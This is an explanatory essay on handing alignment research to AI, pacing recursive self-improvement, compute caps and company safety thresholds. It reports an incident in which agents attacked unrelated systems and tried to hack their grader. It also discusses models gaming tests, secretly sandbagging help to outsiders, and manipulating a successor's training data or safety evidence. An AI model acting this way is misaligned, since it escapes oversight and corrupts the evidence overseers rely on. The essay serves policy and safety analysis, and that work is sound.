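Nobody can yet show that each AI system in a chain would align its successor, but laboratories already have to decide how much alignment research to hand to AI. Some researchers want to automate it quickly because companies are automating capability research anyway. Others expect automated alignment to fall behind capability research and would not base a safety plan on it. A third group would keep using AI for safety research but restrict its use in capability research. Few people hold only one of these views. Anthropic, for instance, runs automated alignment projects and also argues for slower capability research.

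### Automating alignment as fast as possible

One argument for handing alignment research to AI is that it would speed up work now slowed by a shortage of people. Chen and colleagues write that human researcher time still limits progress on alignment failures. Researchers have to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without damaging the model's capabilities.

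AI labour is much cheaper. In their August 2026 study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours on one failure would cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

which would pay a person for 6.4 hours. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the chips on which the agents trained their small models. But Anthropic's April project on weak-to-strong supervision used about $22 of computing power per agent-hour, which is still only about a seventh of the human rate.

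Capability research is also changing quickly. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model research and development in February 2026 and about 26% by August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If safety teams relied on human labour while other teams used agents, they wouldn't slow those teams down, and safety research would take as long as before but have less time to finish.

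The main objection is that researchers' time to check results may be scarcer than the labour to produce them. Suppose an agent costs $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150. If the agent spends ten hours on a result and the researcher checks it in one, the total is $190, about an eighth of the $1,500 the researcher would cost for ten hours of work. But if the check also takes ten hours, the total is $1,540 and automation saves nothing. Skipping the check would save money but let errors through undetected.

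Human attention is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Most of the flagged activity, though, is presumably unrelated to alignment research.

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment research doesn't need much human checking. For well-known failures, a benchmark shows whether a fix works, so this work is comparatively safe to automate. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

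This is a good answer for failures that people can measure, but it doesn't cover failures that are new or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test. Chen and colleagues worry that some of these could become dangerous in more capable successors. The low cost of AI labour therefore strongly supports automating measurable alignment research, but it gives little reason to expect the rest to become equally easy.

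A company can also reduce the shortage by reassigning staff. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model and moved more people to security and monitoring (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). These staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Security staff can't necessarily do alignment research, but the example suggests that the shortage depends partly on how a company assigns its people.

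### Feedback that is too dangerous to get

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect alignment research to fall behind capabilities research. Researchers in any field learn by trying something and seeing what happens, but the most informative test is often the most dangerous. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but can mislead, while giving it to a patient is much more informative but may kill the patient.

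Griffin thinks capability research has an easier version of this problem. Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes money. The developer could first reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. Each stage is closer to the real goal and puts more money at risk than the last, but the developer could survive several failures and learn from them.

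Capability researchers can also get feedback on work that is hard to judge directly, because a good research idea should eventually lead to better benchmark results.

The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence with it. If the method failed, researchers might not get a second attempt. They could instead reward work that looks good to human reviewers, but an AI might then learn to write convincing papers instead of correct ones. Capability research could keep improving through trial and error while alignment research improved mainly in appearance.

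Griffin claims only that capability research has safer feedback than alignment research. Automating capability research could still produce a misaligned system. If the difference in feedback persists as AI keeps improving AI, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable, because developers need a solution for each level of capability before AI reaches that level.

The argument depends partly on how much people can learn about superhuman AI from today's alignment research, and partly on how abruptly models change. A reader of Griffin's note replies that progress has been fast but continuous, with shorter gaps between releases. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can learn from failures before they become catastrophic.

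Some of this feedback already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident gave developers a real failure to study, and it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

The same essay shows the limit of this reply. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual progress gives developers warnings, but later warnings may come from much more costly incidents, and developers still have to act on the early ones.

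The same reader points out that people find alignment difficult when there is no measurable goal. That is a fair point about whether AI would do worse than people, but it doesn't answer Griffin's worry about speed, since AI could still accelerate capability research more than alignment research.

### Alignment research may slow down

Chen and colleagues expect what they call "recursive self-alignment" to slow down naturally, as the remaining failures appear only after days of agent work and only in some attempts.

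Suppose five agents test 150 methods. If each method takes half an hour to train, as in the August study, the training takes 15 hours. If each test takes three days, the search takes 90 days. Fifty agents could finish in nine days, but each would be testing its idea without knowing the results of the 49 other tests running at the same time.

Rare failures make this worse. If a failure appears in one long run out of 100, developers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need many more to tell whether a new method had made it less common.

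Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising experiments. If the model ruled out 80% of the 150 methods, five agents would finish the search in 18 days instead of 90. The model could learn from past experiments, but it might be least accurate on new kinds of failure, and agents would never test a good method that it rejected.

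Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will progress more slowly than capability research, not that it will stop. Capability research also has slow experiments, including large training runs. But a capability researcher can usually see whether a model completed a difficult task, while an alignment researcher may have to wait for a failure that the model rarely shows.

### Whether the plan is an excuse to keep racing

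A company that expects AI to solve alignment later may see less reason to slow down now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI to speed up safety research. If Lifland is right, these plans could make continued development look safer than it is.

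The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related charge about Anthropic's rules for releasing models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company has said it will keep up with its competitors even if a release would be unsafe. His charge raises the same question of whether poor safety results would ever stop development.

Anthropic can point to its recent delay as evidence that AI companies might slow down for safety. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

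But the company would be judging itself, under pressure from investors and competitors. It could make a more convincing commitment by naming in advance the results that would lead it to stop capability research. For example, it could promise to stop if its automated repairs failed on a new model. Without such a commitment, outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety plan is just an excuse to continue.

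### Slowing capability research while safety research continues

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One aim would be to let alignment research catch up. The company argued that pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company led.

By September, Amodei wanted companies to start slowing capability progress. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about these dangers. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

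According to Huamani and Ortutay, OpenAI believes recursive self-improvement could help with alignment, but that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement a goal worth pursuing. OpenAI wrote that the decision to pursue it should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices.

Slowing capability research would make automated alignment research more useful. If AI makes some safety research three times as fast, a one-year delay allows as much of that research as three years would without AI. The delay also gives people more time to check the results.

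#### Restricting the newest model

Anthropic has begun a small experiment: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future AI. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) leaves the company free to use the model for alignment research immediately. Amodei proposes an industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

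A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research m times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets research back by about

w(1 − 1/m)

days. With a 60-day wait, that is 10 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The wait therefore matters most when a new model is a large improvement.

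*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. Häggström's simpler estimate for the 14-day wait is 84 days. It assumes six generations of models and no progress during the waits, so it probably overstates the delay, in Anthropic's favor. All these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

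The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter rule in June 2026, in a thread that Willison quotes. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement down himself, but he thinks a leading company that wants to slow it down should accept this limit.

Anthropic had just done nearly the opposite by announcing that its new Claude model would secretly give less effective help to outsiders developing frontier language models. The company could still use its own best model for such research. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew them after researchers objected.

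Howard argued that this rule would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a competitor could still use the leading model to build a better one. The competitor would have to stop using its new model for frontier research, and another company could overtake it. The rule would stop a laboratory from using its best model to extend its lead, but it might help less careful companies catch up. It would also need to specify whether aligning a frontier model counts as frontier research.

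#### Dividing the computing power

Laboratories could instead limit how much computing power they spend on capabilities. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

These two figures don't show how much of the AI-driven work was on safety, which could have been anywhere from none of it to half. The 6% may also understate the company's safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. One week at one company is also little evidence about the industry.

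In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to publish such figures regularly and let an independent auditor verify them. They would then cap capability research. In their invented example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of all computing power, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to customers.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use that time to agree on something more lasting.

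ptd (2026) makes a less ambitious proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. The comparison shows that an industry can spend this much on safety, but nuclear engineers have a much better idea of what their safety equipment will do.

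In Gan's model, extra safety research can use computing power taken from customers rather than from capability research, mostly early in the period of rapid progress. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

This result depends on computing power producing knowledge that makes later AI safer. If Griffin is right about the lack of safe feedback, more computing power might produce much less of that knowledge, and slowing down might matter more. Gan's figures are therefore a good argument for spending more on safety but a weak argument against slowing down.

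Any cap also needs a definition of capability research, but much safety research can also be used to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research because they consider it better to restrict some harmless work than to exempt work that speeds up AI. They would largely ignore projects that use little computing power. If the exemption for safety work proved too hard to enforce, they would consider dropping it. Small alignment experiments could still continue, but an automated project that trained large models would count towards the cap.

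#### Competition and verification

Competition is the most serious obstacle to all these limits. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders said the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Even Anthropic adopted a much shorter waiting period than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone.

An agreement would help only if companies could verify that others were keeping it. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Independent evaluators inside each company could make cheating harder, but they may not be able to publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,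 saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so outside evaluators may be able to confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how it builds its models.

### Stopping instead of slowing down

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that making AI research fully autonomous was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

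Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and the United States to seek an agreement with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland expects a safe transition to need many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow without an agreement.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

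Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else set and enforce the limits.

AI could still help align existing models during a pause in capability research, but bootstrapping would stop because no laboratory would be building a stronger successor. Researchers would have more time but only today's AI to help them. The choice between pausing and continuing depends largely on whether alignment needs insights that only more capable models could provide. If it does, progress might eventually stop during a pause. If people can solve the problem with current models and enough time, building stronger ones adds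 unnecessary risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to affect the world at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. They favour making society more resilient.

If most of the economy adopts AI slowly, society may have more time to respond than the fastest forecasts suggest. But that wouldn't necessarily slow research inside an AI company, which can use a new model before releasing it. Better institutions could limit the harm from a misaligned model and force companies to be more careful, but somebody would still have to find out how to align the next one.

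## How company thresholds, laws and proposed bans draw the line

A limit on self-improving AI works only if people can tell when it applies. AI companies have written definitions into their safety policies, which describe the precautions they will take once AI can do enough of their research. Lawmakers and scientists have proposed broader rules. Most of these texts clearly cover case D, in which an AI builds a more capable successor on its own. It is less clear whether they cover case B, in which agents run an alignment project on small models, or case C, in which a model writes the data that aligns a stronger successor.

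### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of the two ways the company can reach its threshold for automated AI research is replacement, which means its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

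The other is acceleration, when AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest rate the company has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the acceleration must seem likely to increase.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' growth:

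9² = 81.

If computing power still grew 3-fold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold increase. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Researchers could therefore become twice as productive without the company reaching its threshold. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April which kind of doubling it meant, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was ambiguous.

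Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. The company had in effect raised the threshold as its models approached it, although it kept a separate one for the risk of sabotage.

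By summer the higher threshold was close too. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

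On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

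Counting expected progress makes sense, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and regular risk reports, which at least one independent outside expert would review. The policy bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing the reports. METR seems to qualify as a reviewer. Chan and Huamani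 (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models.

The original 2023 policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it is unlikely to have such evidence when there are several strong competitors.

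Automated alignment research brings Anthropic closer to the acceleration threshold only if it also makes capabilities improve faster, so companies could run many projects like case B without reaching it. AI that could do all of the company's capability research but none of its alignment research would not meet the replacement test, because it could not replace the entire research staff. Many safety researchers fear this situation most, and the acceleration test would probably cover it.

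Case C fits better under another threshold in the same policy, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models inside AI companies, which could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The threshold doesn't depend on whether the older model is doing safety research or whether the successor becomes more capable.

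### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, by which OpenAI means fully automated AI research.

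OpenAI would consider a model Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. A company whose progress had tripled in speed would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's speed threshold. OpenAI's speed test also comes late because the pace has to last for months. If a generation takes four weeks, a company that waits three months to confirm the pace will have built three more generations by then.

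At the High level, OpenAI won't deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards, and its framework calls for a halt to development until it does.

OpenAI's High level describes an assistant comparable to a mid-career engineer. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 resembles that assistant but is less useful, because it needs well-defined tasks. The Critical level seems further away, since OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most tasks of four to eight hours unaided in October.

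OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached these levels. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's models, which already surpass people at some narrow tasks. Without a criterion, the company could keep deciding that its models haven't reached that level.

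Google DeepMind also uses acceleration and replacement as criteria. In its September 2025 framework, a model reached one critical level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind (2025) reviews the case that it is safe before releasing it. For the critical levels in advanced AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

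The phrase "improving AI" doesn't make clear whether a model that could replace only an alignment team would count. But full replacement was probably still some time away this September, when people at Google DeepMind directed most of the AI's coding there.

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which combines the risks of automated AI research and misalignment in one domain. The framework now also tracks stealth and situational awareness, a model's abilities to hide what it does and to understand its own circumstances. These abilities matter for case C because a model could use them to hide a flaw in its successor's training data. According to the assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update is an improvement, but the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

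### Public rules and proposals

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of people losing control of a model. The Code lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes.

This wording is broad enough to cover case C, and arguably case B, because a model can be improved without becoming more capable. But the Code treats such work as a source of risk to assess rather than forbidding it. Companies also define their own risk levels. For example, the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets levels for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published it to show how its practices fit both the Code and California's AI law. Public rules can therefore have the same weaknesses as company thresholds.

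American lawmakers are considering a more direct limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

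A limit on capability growth does not require a definition of safety research, because it applies to the resulting model. Suppose the government allowed a company's best model to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and the company released a model that gained 15 in a year. The company would have broken the limit even if it had called every project safety research. Cases B and C would count toward the limit only if they contributed to the gain.

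However, the company could hide its strongest model or train it to do badly on the index. The limit could also discourage useful safety work, because a company already at 10 points would have a reason to reject an alignment method that made its model two points more capable.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period, which he describes as a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". It would restrict only work that makes future frontier models more capable, so it probably would not cover case B and would cover case C only if the alignment data also improved the successor's capabilities.

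In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a much simpler rule at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Their statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among others, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a company can't avoid it by having a model build a separate successor.

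On a natural reading, the rule requires both approval and assistance, so a manager who approved a fully automated project but gave no further help would still break the rule. Case B falls outside the rule because the small models are weaker than the agents that train them. Case C is allowed if people approve the work and take part in it, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. The statement has no exemption for safety research, but it also sets no standard for approval, so people could meet that requirement by approving work they don't understand.

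Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, want a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping current, safe applications available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

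The treaty would therefore rule out case D. It would also rule out case C if training the stronger successor exceeded the treaty's limits, even if the older model aligned it well. Alignment experiments on small models could probably continue, but someone would have to decide whether a result brought superintelligence closer, which is often unclear at the time.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover case B? | Does it cover case C? | Could a company avoid it by relabelling capability work? |
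|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Only if capabilities improve faster | Only if capabilities improve faster | No, because it measures overall progress |
| Anthropic's misalignment threshold | Only if the agents could do serious damage | Yes, if the older model could sabotage the successor | No, because the purpose is irrelevant |
| OpenAI's Critical level | No | No | Not easily, but OpenAI judges itself |
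| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, as a risk to assess | Yes, as a risk to assess | Not easily |
| SAFE AI Act's limit on growth | Only through its effect on capabilities | Only through its effect on capabilities | No, if the government can measure capabilities |
| Beijing statement | No | Only without human approval and assistance | No |
| Proposed treaty | Only if it brings superintelligence closer | Yes, if the successor is over the limits | Possibly, for research below the limits |

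A company could still avoid triggering an acceleration threshold like Anthropic's without relabelling any projects. The threshold is met only if automation is a substantial cause of faster progress, so the company could attribute the speedup to more staff or computing power.

### An exemption for safety research

The exemption matters most for rules that restrict particular kinds of research, such as waiting periods and caps on computing power. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as Häggström quotes it, so alignment research is exempt. Amodei has suggested the period could get longer, according to The Straits Times.

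Amodei's slightly different wording for a law, which Lifland quotes, would prohibit using the new model "to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models, so it depends less on researchers' intentions. Suppose a team uses a new model to make its successor more honest, and the successor becomes a better research assistant as a result. The team can start this work immediately under Anthropic's rule, but may have to wait under Amodei's proposed law, depending on how a regulator interprets "enhance".

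The best reason to exempt safety research is that it can't catch up if the same rule slows it down too. Researchers also have to run the new model to find out whether it is safe to use, and a rule against running it would prevent that.

An exemption would also protect research that contributes little to capabilities. Most academic teams can't train anything close to a frontier model, and making them prove that each experiment was harmless would take a lot of work for little benefit.

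But companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability work as safety research. Suppose a company wants a better coding agent. It could start a project to stop agents from gaming their tests, create thousands of programming tasks with stricter tests, and train its next model on them. The model would probably cheat less, and it would also become a better programmer. The company could honestly call this safety research, so a regulator could not detect the relabeling by looking for false claims.

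A regulator would need to see the training data, the results and how the company used them. Companies consider much of this secret, as METR's redacted assessment shows. Requiring a capability test before and after each exempt project would help, but such tests can miss gains that are small or in skills they don't cover.

Limiting the size of the exemption seems more practical. If a government capped capability research at 20% of a company's computing power and exempted all safety research, the company could relabel enough projects to use another 20% on capabilities, twice the permitted amount. If the exemption covered only 5% of its computing power, relabelling could exceed the cap by at most a quarter. Westover and Sheffield's proposal largely ignores small projects for a similar reason.

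Stricter rules for large projects could slow down valuable safety work. A regulator could approve larger exemptions case by case, with outside experts checking a random sample of the results.

None of this deals with the danger that the model doing the safety research is misaligned. A new frontier model is usually the one people understand least, and an exemption for alignment research could let it write its successor's training data on its first day. A company that delayed only capability research would then restrict the model's work on faster software while giving it a chance to influence the next model's goals.

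Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It recommends that developers apply very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind their risk assessments, and consider the possibility that the AI has manipulated key evidence. But the quoted terms of its waiting period don't cover this danger.

A better exemption would depend on what the model can affect as well as the purpose of the research. Researchers could test a new model immediately and use it for small, isolated experiments. The model could write training data for a successor only after it had passed safety tests, and people would have to check the data without relying on the model's judgement. The same conditions would apply whether the data was meant to improve the successor's mathematics or its honesty.
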